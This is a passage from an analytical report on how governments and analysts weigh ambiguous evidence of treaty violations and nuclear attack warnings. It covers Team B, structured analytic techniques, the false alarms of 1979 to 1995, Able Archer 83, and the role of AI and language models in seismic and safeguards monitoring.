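Pipes defends the conclusion about Soviet thinking. He says that later estimates adopted it, and that the Carter administration came to accept it and changed American nuclear strategy in 1980. An encyclopedia article, also titled *Team B*, quotes a later writer who concedes that the team made mistakes but says Russian sources prove it "fundamentally correct on all the key issues". *From the Archives* (2025), from the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank, argues that the errors Team B identified still distort American assessments.

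Howard Stoertz, who ran the official estimate, replied to Pipes that its analysts had been growing more worried for years because of evidence of the Soviet buildup. He agreed that later estimates improved because analysts paid more attention to Soviet military doctrine, and he gave the outside teams some of the credit. On the available evidence, Team B was right that analysts had neglected what Soviet officers wrote, but it was wrong to fill gaps in the evidence about weapons with the most dangerous possibility. An accusation that a state has broken a weapons limit depends mostly on that kind of evidence.

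The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) concluded that Team B's membership had predetermined its findings. It did not judge whether the findings were correct, and Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that nobody could assess an estimate's quality without asking whether it was true. Senator Gary Hart saw value in worst-case analysis but thought the main estimate should give the director's best judgement of what was likely. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought it reasonable to pick people who disagreed with the estimates, since the aim was to find out why the estimates had gone wrong.

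### Testing the analysis of competing hypotheses

After the attacks of September 2001 and the failure over Iraq, Congress required American intelligence agencies to use "structured analytic techniques", which are set procedures meant to counter bias. One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, devised by Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran. An analyst using it works roughly as follows:

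1. List all the plausible explanations, ideally so that exactly one must be true.
2. List the evidence, including anything expected but missing.
3. Rate each item against every explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove items that do not help to tell the explanations apart.
5. Add up only the negative ratings for each explanation, and rank the least contradicted one first.
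6. Check how far the ranking depends on a few items that might be wrong or staged.
7. Report on all the explanations, and say what future events would change the ranking.

For the rocket factory, with the night wagons from the earlier example, the table might look like this:

| Evidence | Missiles, carelessly hidden | Missiles, carefully hidden | Space rockets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence and guards | +1 | +1 | +1 |
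| Covered wagons leave at night | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| No warhead store found | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| Sum of negative ratings | −2 | 0 | −1 |

The method discards the fence because it fits every explanation, which helps correct for confirmation bias. But the method ranks carefully hidden missiles first, because no evidence contradicts them. With the probabilities used above, Bayes' rule gives space rockets 74%, carefully hidden missiles 23% and carelessly hidden ones 3%. Counting only contradictions favours any explanation flexible enough to avoid them, including the assumption of deception.

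In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) criticise the method more generally for discarding supporting evidence, ignoring prior probabilities and never defining "consistent". They also tested it on 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them new to the work. Half were randomly assigned to learn and use the method, while the others worked as they liked.

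The analysts had to judge which of four tribes a detained man belonged to. They knew how common each tribe was, how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe, and which of those characteristics the man had. If the characteristics were independent, the correct probability that he belonged to the hostile Conda tribe was 46%, although the friendly Dengo tribe was the largest. The analysts who used the method were better at judging which characteristics were informative, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate.

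Both groups also gave the parts of a possibility a higher total probability than the whole. An analyst might put the chance that the man was hostile at 50%, but give the two hostile tribes 35% and 30%, which add up to 65%. The same error could inflate the estimated chance of cheating if analysts list many detailed ways a state might cheat and leave compliance as a single item.

Dhami et al. (2019) also studied 50 analysts, apparently the same ones, so the two papers should not count as independent confirmation. The analysts trained in the method skipped some of its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, by Lehner, Adelman and their colleagues, reports an earlier experiment with a more complex task and few participants. The method reduced confirmation bias among people who were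 not analysts, but had no effect on analysts.

In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) found that participants showed less bias when the table had explanations in rows and evidence in columns. Heuer's arrangement, the reverse, did not help. Most of the military analysts in their second study did not show confirmation bias in the first place.

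These experiments give little reason to trust the method's rankings. Because the researchers supplied the explanations, the experiments did not test the method's most plausible benefit, which is making analysts write down an explanation they would otherwise ignore. In 2002, even a badly scored table would have included the possibility that Iraq had destroyed its weapons, if someone had insisted on adding it.

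### Devil's advocates

Few experiments have tested whether appointing a devil's advocate makes intelligence judgements more accurate. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, note that people readily find reasons for explanations they favour but can produce reasons against them if required to. This supports asking every analyst to argue the other side, rather than giving the task to one dissenter whom colleagues can ignore.

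The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that Team B's two technical groups, which debated narrow questions with the official analysts, contributed more constructively than its group on Soviet objectives. On objectives, the agencies sent relatively junior analysts to face prominent outsiders, so the debate was partly a test of seniority. Nobody was assigned to argue that the estimates were too alarming. To avoid these problems, a government weighing an accusation could ask one team to make the best case for guilt and an equally senior team to make the best case for innocence, and then have a third group estimate the probability of a violation.

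### Numbers instead of words

In 1951 American analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, then a leading figure in the CIA's estimates office, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed to the sentence. If a government made accusations only when the odds were at least 50%, some of them would have been advising it to accuse and others not to.

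Dhami, Mandel and colleagues, in *Improving Intelligence Analysis with Decision Science*, call the current use of verbal probabilities ineffective and urge agencies to explore numbers wherever feasible. Numbers can suggest more precision than the evidence supports, though a range such as "20% to 40%" reduces that danger. Reviewers can also check numerical estimates against outcomes, which they can't do in the same way with a phrase like "a serious possibility". If states turn out to have cheated in about 30% of the cases an analyst rated at 30%, those ratings are well calibrated.

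### Training and averaging

Training helps a little. In four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies, less than an hour of instruction in avoiding common biases improved accuracy scores by 6% to 11%, according to *Developing expert political judgment* (2016). The forecasters were predicting public events, and the benefit may not carry over to judging secret activity.

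In the experiment with the four tribes, correcting judgements afterwards helped more. Mandel and colleagues first adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, which can be done by dividing each one by their total. They then averaged the results across analysts. Together, the two steps cut the average error by 61%.

Averaging works because independent errors partly cancel. If analysts' estimates typically miss by 20 percentage points in random directions, the average of 16 independent estimates typically misses by about 5. If half of the variation in their errors comes from a shared cause, such as the same unreliable informant, the average still misses by about 15. Averaging the estimates of Team B's members would not have corrected their common outlook. Analysts should record their estimates before they meet, to keep their errors as independent as possible.

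Prediction markets, in which participants trade on the outcome of events, are another way to combine judgements. Some have claimed that a market run inside the US intelligence agencies beat traditional analysis, but Mandel (2019) urged some scepticism, though he favours combining forecasts.

### How accurate analysts are

In a 2014 study, David Mandel and Alan Barnes compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports with what happened. The analysts were good at telling events that would occur from events that would not. Their main fault was underconfidence, meaning they expressed more doubt than their record justified. Later work on more than 2,000 forecasts found the same fault, most pronounced where analysts were likely to feel most accountable.

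This counts against the idea that intelligence analysts habitually exaggerate. The confident errors about Iraq are famous partly because they did so much harm, and a few famous failures are weak evidence of the usual rate of error. But analysts could later learn the outcomes of the events in the Canadian forecasts. Whether a state has a hidden weapons programme may stay unknown for decades, so analysts get little of the feedback that might keep them accurate.

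Underconfidence can also lead to false accusations. Suppose events that analysts rate at 80% happen 90% of the time, and those they rate at 20% happen 10% of the time. A government that makes accusations at 20% would accuse partners whose real probability of guilt is only 10%. A government that requires 90% would not accuse partners rated at 80%, even though their real probability of guilt meets its threshold. Mandel and colleagues point out that moving underconfident forecasts closer to 0% or 100% removes much of the error. An agency could apply that correction to compliance judgements only if it had kept numerical estimates and later learned which states had cheated.

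## Reading warning signs with minutes or days to decide

Debating rival explanations and averaging analysts' estimates take time. When a warning system reports nuclear missiles in flight, officers have at most about 30 minutes, the time a long-range missile takes to fly between the United States and Russia. American and Russian systems have raised such alarms falsely several times. In November 1983 a NATO exercise also put some Soviet forces on alert, and commanders on both sides had days to judge what the other was doing. These episodes show how people judge ambiguous evidence when they have little time to check it, though none involved an accusation of breaking a treaty.

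### What a deadline changes

A short deadline leaves time for fewer independent checks, so the conclusion depends more on the prior probability. Suppose a country's satellites report a mass launch in 90% of real attacks, but also give a false report on 1 in 200 ordinary days. Its ground radars, which detect missiles only later in their flight, miss 5% of real attacks and report phantom missiles 1% of the time.

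| Probability of an attack that day | Calm period | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Before the alarm | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| After the satellites report a launch | 0.2% | 15% |
| After the radars then see nothing | 0.01% | 0.9% |

The alarm is the same in both columns. An officer who has to decide before radar data arrives relies largely on an earlier guess about how likely the other side is to attack. That guess is highest in a crisis, when commanders are also most ready to act.

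A deadline also makes waiting more expensive. In the earlier rule for accusing, let *M* now be the harm of failing to respond to a real attack and *F* the harm of responding to an imaginary one. Let *d* be the share of *M* that a government would suffer if the attack was real and it waited for a conclusive check. Acting at once is better than waiting only when:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *dM*)

If *M* is four times *F* and waiting would eliminate the chance to respond, the threshold is 20%, as before, but it rises to 71% if waiting would reduce that chance by only a tenth.

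Governments can lower *d* in advance by keeping weapons that would survive a first strike, such as missiles on submarines. In January 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, feared that his country's safety margin was shrinking. He told a West German politician that the Pershing II missiles NATO was about to deploy could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes, according to a record described in the National Security Archive's *Soviet Side 1983 War Scare* (2018).

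*F* depends on which action the government takes. It can order bomber crews to board their aircraft and later call them off, but it cannot recall a missile after launch. A faint suspicion may therefore justify boarding the crews but fall far short of justifying a launch.

### The training tape and the faulty chip

PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes how computers at three American command centres showed a massive Soviet attack shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979. Missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes, and the aircraft from which a president could direct a war took off without him. Six minutes later, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles, and leaders decided against retaliating, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. A technician had put a training tape that simulated an attack into a live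 computer.

All three centres were displaying the output of the same computer, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. The radars, a separate source, detected nothing. The group's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that relations with Moscow were fairly calm, so some officers doubted the warning from the beginning.

On 3 June 1980, US warning screens showed 2 missiles, then none, then 200, according to The Black Vault's *False Nuclear Attack Warning, June 3, 1980*. A computer chip had failed. US-Soviet relations had worsened after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December, but a real attack would not produce numbers that jumped like this, so the operators saw that something was wrong. The same false information appeared three days later. Officials contained it at a lower level this time, but some bomber crews still started their engines,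 according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

Accounts of these alarms conflict, as *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) notes. In the best-known story, told by Kimball (2019), military assistant William Odom woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 3 a.m. on 3 June to say that computers showed 2,200 missiles. Notes Odom made at the time raise doubts about whether the call happened as Brzezinski remembered it.

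The defense secretary told Carter to be prepared for another false alert but said that "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis, in advice reproduced in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). People had caught the earlier errors, but Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, said false alerts were not rare and complained of complacency about them. Repeated false alarms rightly make officers doubt the next one, but that doubt would slow their response if the alarm were real.

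### Petrov's screen and the Norwegian rocket

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system that had been in service for about a year reported missiles coming from the United States. It could give at most 25 minutes' warning. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) reports that the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed the alarm at once and that the General Staff in Moscow accepted his conclusion. Petrov later said the system had shown only five missiles, and nobody would start a nuclear war with five. He also distrusted the new system. The usual explanation is that its sensors had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

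Petrov judged that a real attack was unlikely to produce the evidence he saw. His reasoning relied on an assumption about American plans, and it would have failed against an enemy who tried to disable the Soviet leadership with a handful of missiles. Waiting for the ground radars would have tested the assumption but used up much of the 25 minutes.

On 25 January 1995 Russian radar operators saw a rocket rise off the coast of Norway on a path that resembled a missile launched from an American submarine. Such a missile could have arrived within about ten minutes. Officers alerted President Boris Yeltsin, who activated the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch. They kept tracking the rocket, and after about eight minutes they established that it was heading out to sea. It carried instruments for studying the northern lights, and Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice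 had not reached the radar crews. Relations with Washington were good, so Russian leaders had little reason to expect an attack. How close they came to responding is uncertain, and Yeltsin may have had political reasons to dramatise the episode.

These cases are a biased sample, because people remember a case as a near miss only if someone caught the mistake. Nobody caught it on 1 September 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people. Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB's foreign intelligence arm, told an East German colleague that the Soviet side had been sure it was a spy plane and that "everything pointed in the other direction" from an airliner. Miles reports that the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, decided that November not to shoot down the next stray aircraft, in effect accepting a higher risk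 of letting a spy plane escape.

### RYaN and the demand for signs

RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", was a Soviet intelligence programme for detecting preparations for a surprise nuclear strike. Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers in 1981 that their main objective was "not to miss" such preparations. In February 1983 Moscow sent KGB stations a list of 7 immediate and 13 longer-term tasks. The stated purpose was to lengthen the "period of anticipation", which would make waiting less dangerous.

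The further ahead analysts look, though, the weaker the signs become. Stations had to find out where Western leaders would shelter, how much blood the blood banks held and what church leaders were doing, and to report on two of the tasks at least every two weeks. Other proposed signs included full car parks at government offices, mass slaughter of livestock and museums that closed to move their collections. The National Security Archive judges many of the tasks very poor indicators of an attack, though it thinks watching missile depots might have worked.

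Soviet planners eventually settled on 292 warning signs. If each one appeared for innocent reasons in one fortnight out of 50, about six would be present at any time in peacetime. An analyst who did not know that this was the normal number might find six signs alarming. In October 1983 Soviet intelligence noticed tighter security at American bases and more coded traffic between Washington and London. The bases had tightened security after the bombing of a US Marine barracks in Beirut, and the two governments were discussing the American invasion of Grenada, a former British colony.

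The reporting rules made this worse. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, stations had to pass on alarming information even if they doubted it. The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, describes officers who did not believe the Americans planned to attack but dutifully sent whatever suspicious evidence they could find. Moscow could then read the reports as confirming the fear that had led it to request them. The growing number of briefing papers on Iraq in 2002 misled American officials in a similar way.

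The programme also included a computer model. American reviewers later described its database of 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors and its estimate that Soviet power would fall to 45% of American power by 1984. That estimate could indicate Soviet weakness, but not whether the United States intended to attack.

### The exercise

Able Archer 83 was a NATO exercise held from 7 to 11 November 1983. Headquarters staff practised moving from conventional to nuclear war, with no troops in the field. In the scenario, an enemy called Orange attacked Western Europe and used chemical weapons. NATO responded with nuclear strikes, then launched more when the first did not stop the advance. The exercise ended on schedule.

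NATO held it every year, so the exercise alone was no evidence of an attack. Only departures from earlier years could be. Jones (2013), in *The 1983 War Scare*, lists several:

- It followed a war game in which 170 flights under radio silence had brought 19,000 American soldiers to Europe.
- Commanders practised moving to their alternate war headquarters.
- They used new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons.
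- Participants several times referred to B-52 bomber flights as "strikes", then corrected themselves.

NATO had also substantially changed its message formats. Before the exercise began, it simulated a rise through the alert levels, whereas earlier exercises had started at general alert. Some aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

Other changes made the exercise look less threatening. According to NATO's own summary, the 1983 exercise contained less nuclear play than its predecessors. Miles adds that Washington kept President Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of it to show that it was only a rehearsal. But the KGB had warned in its February directive that a real attack might be disguised as manoeuvres, so an analyst who took that warning seriously could treat any realistic exercise as suspicious.

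Soviet forces reacted more strongly than in earlier years. They flew more than 36 intelligence missions, suspended other flights from 4 to 10 November and moved nuclear weapons by helicopter to the units that would use them. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) takes these details from a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers to the White House.

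### The case that the fear was real

The board examined hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. It had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried, and thought at least some of their forces were preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike launched under cover of the exercise. It wrote that the United States might have inadvertently placed relations "on a hair trigger". A 1984 intelligence estimate had concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. The board called such judgements overconfident and said assessments given to the president had understated the risks.

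It traced the error to mirror imaging. American analysts knew their own government would not start a nuclear war, and they assumed Soviet leaders knew it too. Agencies were also slow. The Defense Intelligence Agency did not report the grounding of Soviet aircraft until a week after it began, when the exercise was nearly over.

Soviet sources give this some support. On 19 November the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, wrote that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from real deployments for attack. A confidential military journal repeated the point in February 1984, when the claim had less value as propaganda. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later wrote that Andropov, unlike the other Soviet leaders Dobrynin had served, believed while head of the KGB that the Reagan administration was actively preparing for war.

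A 1989 memorandum by the American general Leonard Perroots had prompted the board's review. Perroots, who had been intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe in 1983, wrote that the alert in one Soviet air army "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons", and asked what might have happened if American forces had raised their own alert in response. The State Department published the memorandum in February 2021, according to the National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare “Potentially Disastrous”* (2021).

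### The case that leaders never expected an attack

Miles argues that the story depends too heavily on Gordievsky. Gordievsky recalled a telegram of 8 or 9 November that suggested a countdown to war might have begun, but nobody has found it in the archives. Miles instead used the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies, which show RYaN as an unfinished research project that the KGB had placed in a research institute outside its operational branches. A month before the exercise, Kryuchkov told East German intelligence that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". Planners did not finish the list of 292 indicators until 1986. East Germany's foreign intelligence chief, Markus Wolf, thought the project a "burdensome waste of time".

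East German officers knew the exercise's script beforehand and wrote that it did not reflect NATO's view of the international situation. Their spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. Soviet officers listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real order. The Politburo mostly discussed domestic affairs at its first two meetings after the exercise. Several senior officers and officials later denied that anyone had expected an attack.

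Miles dates the end of the alert to 9 November, when the exercise was moving to the nuclear stage, which would be a strange time for frightened commanders to relax. But the board reported that aircraft were grounded until 10 November, so this argument depends on which measures count as part of the alert. Miles attributes some of the alert to the Soviet national holiday on 7 November and some to a wish to show NATO that Soviet forces were ready.

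He also cites Petrov, arguing that if commanders had feared a surprise attack, they would have questioned such a quick dismissal of the warning. This is good evidence if the screen showed a mass launch, as he says. But if it showed five missiles, even a fearful commander might have accepted Petrov's reasoning.

*Newly released documents shed light on 1983 nuclear war scare with Soviets* (Jones and Hoffman, 2021) reported that Soviet fighter-bombers in East Germany had stood on alert loaded with nuclear bombs. In *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (2021), a reply to the release of the Perroots memorandum, Miles objects that the memorandum describes aircraft fitted with jamming equipment and does not prove that they carried live nuclear weapons. He also notes that in 1983 Perroots told his commander there was "insufficient evidence" to raise the real alert level. Perroots changed his mind years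 later because he learned of Gordievsky's reports, not because he learned anything new about what Soviet forces had done.

### How far the evidence goes

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The National Security Archive concedes that there is no evidence of an "imminent" Soviet launch, and Miles accepts that some units raised their readiness. Both sides can draw on the testimony of General Viktor Yesin of the Soviet missile forces, who recalled that his forces went on combat alert and that commanders knew NATO was holding an exercise.

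Miles makes the stronger case about the leadership. If a scare in the Politburo would have left a trace in the open records and memoirs four times out of five, then finding none should cut the odds of a scare to about a fifth of what they were. The search is weaker evidence about air force commanders, whose records remain closed, and about Andropov, who was gravely ill and away from the Kremlin, though his guards recalled no emergency visits. There is good evidence that Soviet leaders feared American intentions in general and that some air units prepared for nuclear war, but not that anyone in Moscow came close to ordering a strike.

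Recently released documents have not filled the gap in the evidence. The National Security Archive (2025) reported that the State Department had deleted 15 pages about the episode, including the Perroots memorandum, from its official history. In response, the archive published several papers, including a report in which the CIA wrote that "we do not know" how far the war scare was real fear and how far Soviet agencies had used it for their own ends. It also published the CIA's reply to Perroots, in which the agency called the Soviet alert "worrisome" and warned that another officer in his position might have recommended a precautionary American alert, with serious consequences.

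A precaution that seems harmless to the side taking it may look to the other side like preparation for an attack. In 1979 American bomber crews boarded their planes and got off again within minutes. If the Americans had raised their alert in November 1983, Soviet officers who already suspected the exercise would have seen the sign they had been told to look for. For Perroots, *F* was therefore much larger than the inconvenience to his own forces, and by the board's account he had no guidance from which he could have known this. The board called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed".

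### From attack warnings to treaty charges

Some of these lessons apply directly to suspected treaty violations. Analysts should find out whether several reports came in only because someone had asked for them. They can also agree in advance which independent check would settle a suspicion, and keep that check ready. Both steps matter more if monitors rely on automated alarms, or if a state could break out of an agreement quickly, as it might under a limit on AI.

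Other lessons do not transfer to treaty disputes, which usually allow months or years to decide. The argument over Soviet test yields lasted more than a decade, and waiting did little military harm, so *d* was small. A government can also withdraw a mistaken charge, as the United States did in 1990, but it cannot undo a retaliatory strike. A government that doubts a report of cheating may never learn whether it was right, while an officer who doubts a missile warning finds out within half an hour.

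Disbelief served Petrov well, but it would be a poor guide for a treaty inspector. A surprise nuclear attack on any given day is so improbable that most alarms from even a good warning system will be false. Cheating on a treaty is far more common, as the Krasnoyarsk radar and the Sverdlovsk outbreak showed, and a state that cheats will often try to look innocent.

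## Using AI to sort the evidence

Treaty monitors use computers to sort seismic signals, compare satellite images, and search trade records and scientific papers, and have begun using them to draft reports. This work is slower than attack warning, where computers raised false alarms in 1979 and 1980 and people caught them. Monitors use these programs mainly because of the volume of material. The IAEA (2018) reported that new software had raised the number of open-source items it collected from tens of thousands a year to 140 million. Many of these programs rely on machine learning, which finds patterns in past examples instead of following rules that people wrote.

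### The test-ban lists

The organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban has a long public record of using both software and analysts to interpret the same signals. Its software groups signals from different stations into events and estimates the time, place and size of each. According to Qorbani, Wang and colleagues, in *25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO*, the first automatic list of events comes out an hour behind real time, and fuller lists follow at four and six hours. Analysts then correct the last list, and the organisation aims to publish a reviewed bulletin within ten days.

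*Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 587,407 events on the first automatic list, from 2013 to 2023, with the analysts' list and found matches for only 42%. Analysts discarded only some of the other 58%, because the programs also drop events when they revise the list. *Exploiting the skills of waveform data analysts* (Pearce and Spiliopoulos, 2010) reported, after ten years of such reviews, that analysts discarded almost 30% of events on the final automatic list and substantially changed another 50%.

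The programs also miss real events. In *Analysis and Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts*, Wang, Bittner and colleagues (2023) found that analysts had added 27% of the events on their list by hand between 2010 and 2022. One was a magnitude 4.4 event off the coast of Chile that eight seismic stations had recorded. The programs misidentified the waves at nearly all the stations, put the event on the first list and then dropped it.

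False events on these lists are not accusations. Most arise when a program combines unrelated signals from distant stations. The program considers only the stations that recorded a signal, whereas an analyst also checks for stations that should have recorded the event but did not.

Cohen and colleagues trained a program to make the same check. For each of 45 stations, they estimated the probability of detecting an event of a given size, depth and distance. A proposed event becomes less credible if a station that should have detected it did not. They tested the method on 61,658 events from a year that was not in the training data. A simple version, which used only the event's depth, its size and the number of stations, caught 30% of the false events while wrongly flagging 5% of the real ones. Adding the comparison with what each station should have recorded raised the share of false events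 caught to 59%. A more complex model caught 72%, but its decisions are harder to explain.

A poster on the same data, Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues, in *Identifying Misformed Events Using Classification Techniques and Likelihood-Based Model Fit Scores*, gives several points on what O'Neill would call the identification curve:

| Real events wrongly flagged | False events caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 45% |
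| 2.5% | 59% |
| 5% | 72% |
| 10% | 82% |

If the test year had the usual share of real events, the 5% setting would spare analysts about 26,000 false events but wrongly flag about 1,300 real ones as false. A test-ban monitor could not simply delete those 1,300. The program learned from analysts' decisions, including their mistakes, and had no confirmed hidden tests to learn from. A muffled explosion would look like a weak event that few stations recorded, which is the kind the automatic lists already tend to miss. To guard against cheating, the designers kept location out of the final decision, because a state that learned which regions the program discounted could test there.

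### When violations are rare

In a hypothetical agreement covering 2,000 sites, 10 sites are cheating. A program that examines satellite images flags 90% of the cheating sites and mistakenly flags 2% of the others. It therefore flags 9 cheating sites and about 40 compliant ones. An official who hears that the program "catches 90% of cheats" may conclude that a flagged site is 90% likely to be cheating, but by Bayes' rule the probability is only about 18% (9 of 49).

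The flags are still useful. A flagged site has an 18% probability of cheating, up from 0.5% before the flag, and inspectors can visit 49 sites instead of 2,000. A government might reasonably ask about all 49 in private, but publicly charging them all would mean about 40 false accusations.

Now suppose another program examines electricity records, with the same error rates as the image program but unrelated mistakes. Of the 49 sites, it would flag about 8 of the 9 cheats and 1 of the 40 compliant sites. A site that both programs flagged would be about 91% likely to be cheating. But requiring both flags would let about two of the ten cheats escape, instead of one.

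If the additional program had instead learned from the same images and made the same mistakes, it would flag the same 49 sites and the probability would stay at 18%. Its agreement would look like corroboration, as it did in 1979 when three command centres fed by one computer agreed. Real programs usually fall between these extremes, because a plant with an unusual but lawful process, for example, may look odd both from above and in its electricity use.

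Reducing wrong flags also protects the accused more than catching more cheats does. If the image program caught all ten cheats, 20% of its flags would be correct. If it still caught nine but wrongly flagged only 1% of compliant sites, 31% would be correct.

### Machines that look for innocent explanations

A program can reduce false alarms by testing for harmless causes. The test-ban organisation runs standard checks on its reviewed events to identify those with natural or other non-nuclear causes. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham expect the checks to clear 32% of events. Another 35% are too small to consider, 19% have too little data, and 14% remain uncleared.

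An uncleared event is still very unlikely to be a nuclear test, so it should not count as a suspected one. Qorbani and colleagues count 760,000 events in the reviewed bulletins from 1999 to 2023. If the checks failed to clear 14% of them, more than 100,000 would remain, yet there were only six known nuclear tests in those years, all by North Korea. Even if the checks never cleared a real test, failing to clear an event would raise the probability that it was a test only about sevenfold, from roughly one in 127,000 to one in 18,000.

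Programs can also apply one standard to every country. In the 150-kiloton dispute, a program that processed every country's tests the same way would have counted apparent American breaches alongside the Soviet ones, without anyone having to volunteer their own country for comparison.

A single standard can still be wrong for every state it covers, or for one in particular, as the Nevada formula was for Soviet tests. A program trained mainly on sites in open, well-photographed countries could similarly misjudge sites in a secretive one, so its owners should measure its error rates separately for each country or type of site.

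### The dispute over Iran

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had not complied with its nuclear safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day. Some critics then claimed that software had produced the finding. The Ron Paul Institute, an American group opposed to military intervention, repeated a blog's claim that the resolution drew on Mosaic, which it described as an AI system made by the American data company Palantir. Mona Ali Khalil, a former IAEA legal officer, wrote more cautiously in the PassBlue opinion essay *Palantir, Seemingly Everywhere All at Once* (2025) that Palantir had "apparently" played a role in the agency's report.

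The IAEA describes MOSAIC as a wider modernisation of its computer systems. The project cost €41 million, employed 150 in-house staff and produced more than 20 applications that help plan inspections, process states' declarations and collect information. This description does not rule out a contribution from Palantir.

The stated grounds for the finding did not depend on software. On 9 June, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the board that Iran had repeatedly failed to answer the agency's questions or to give technically credible answers (UN News, 2025). In October he denied that the agency blindly followed an AI platform. He said AI helped filter and order information while inspectors drew the conclusions, according to Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025), an automated summary of his remarks. That matches the agency's position before the dispute. IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence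 for Nuclear Verification* (2025), which summarises a January 2025 workshop, says AI can prioritise open-source information and help review surveillance footage but cannot "recommend safeguards conclusions".

People can check without a program whether Iran answered a question, so the public evidence favours Grossi on how the agency reached its finding. That evidence does not show how far software influenced which questions inspectors asked. ZNetwork, a site hostile to Palantir, cites a 2018 Bloomberg report that the company's tool helped the agency "plan and justify unscheduled probes". Inspectors who repeatedly visit sites selected by a program will find more unexplained details there, much as extra satellite coverage of Iraqi depots produced more sightings of tanker trucks. The agency could check for this by also visiting some sites at random and comparing how often questions arose at each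 group of sites.

### When people defer to the machine

Keeping a person in charge helps only if the person sometimes overrules the program. Psychologists use the term automation bias for accepting automated advice without enough checking. In the invented example, if an analyst judged the 49 flagged sites independently, and as accurately as the electricity program, the probability that a site the analyst confirmed was cheating would rise to 91%. If the same analyst approved half the flags without looking and judged the rest properly, the probability would reach only 30%. A government that believed a careful person had reviewed every flag could make about 20 false accusations without knowing why.

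The test-ban analysts show that people can resist this habit. In 2023 they changed the timing of 42% of the wave arrivals they reviewed and renamed 33%, according to *Impact of interactive analysis on Primary Array Seismic stations detections* (Alamneh, Qorbani Chegeni and colleagues, 2025). But those analysts are specialists who see the original signals and whose job is to correct the list. An official who receives a risk score without the underlying data can't check or correct it in the same way. The analysts also have more work than they can handle. Qorbani and colleagues report that at least 20% of the workload exceeds the unit's capacity, so the unit often needs outside help.

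A high correction rate also doesn't show how many of the program's errors the analysts accepted. An agency could measure this by giving comparable groups of analysts the same cases, showing only one group the program's verdicts, and making some of those verdicts wrong on purpose. The difference between the groups' error rates on those cases would show how much analysts defer to the program. Having analysts record their own estimates before seeing the program's would reduce that deference.

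### Language models in intelligence agencies

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read and write reports in addition to sorting them. In 2024 the CIA was using one to summarise published material, according to Ewbank (2024). The agency's technology chief, Nand Mulchandani, told Fortune (2024) that analysts had to know "with absolute certainty" where information came from. Officials insisted that AI would not replace analysts.

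In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had used AI to produce an intelligence report without human involvement for the first time (Semafor, *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans*, 2026). He expected all of its analytic platforms to have AI "co-workers" within two years. Their planned tasks include drafting assessments, spotting trends and verifying findings (The Decoder, *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*). People would remain part of the process (Government Executive, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026).

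Shared mistakes matter most when an assessment is being checked. If the same model drafts and checks an assessment, the check may repeat the draft's errors, like the additional program that flagged the same 49 sites. A checker that receives the original evidence without the draft is more likely to catch them.

Language models can also produce fluent answers that are false. The IAEA workshop called such "hallucinations" an inevitable feature of current models, and noted that any system for finding information may return an answer when it should report that it has none. In *Optimizing Geospatial Assessments for Nuclear Safeguards Applications with Large Language Models*, a team at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States tested models on a narrower task, identifying places mentioned in open-source text. Ambiguous names, vague descriptions and misinformation often made the models less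 accurate, and the team used authoritative map data to make the results more reliable.

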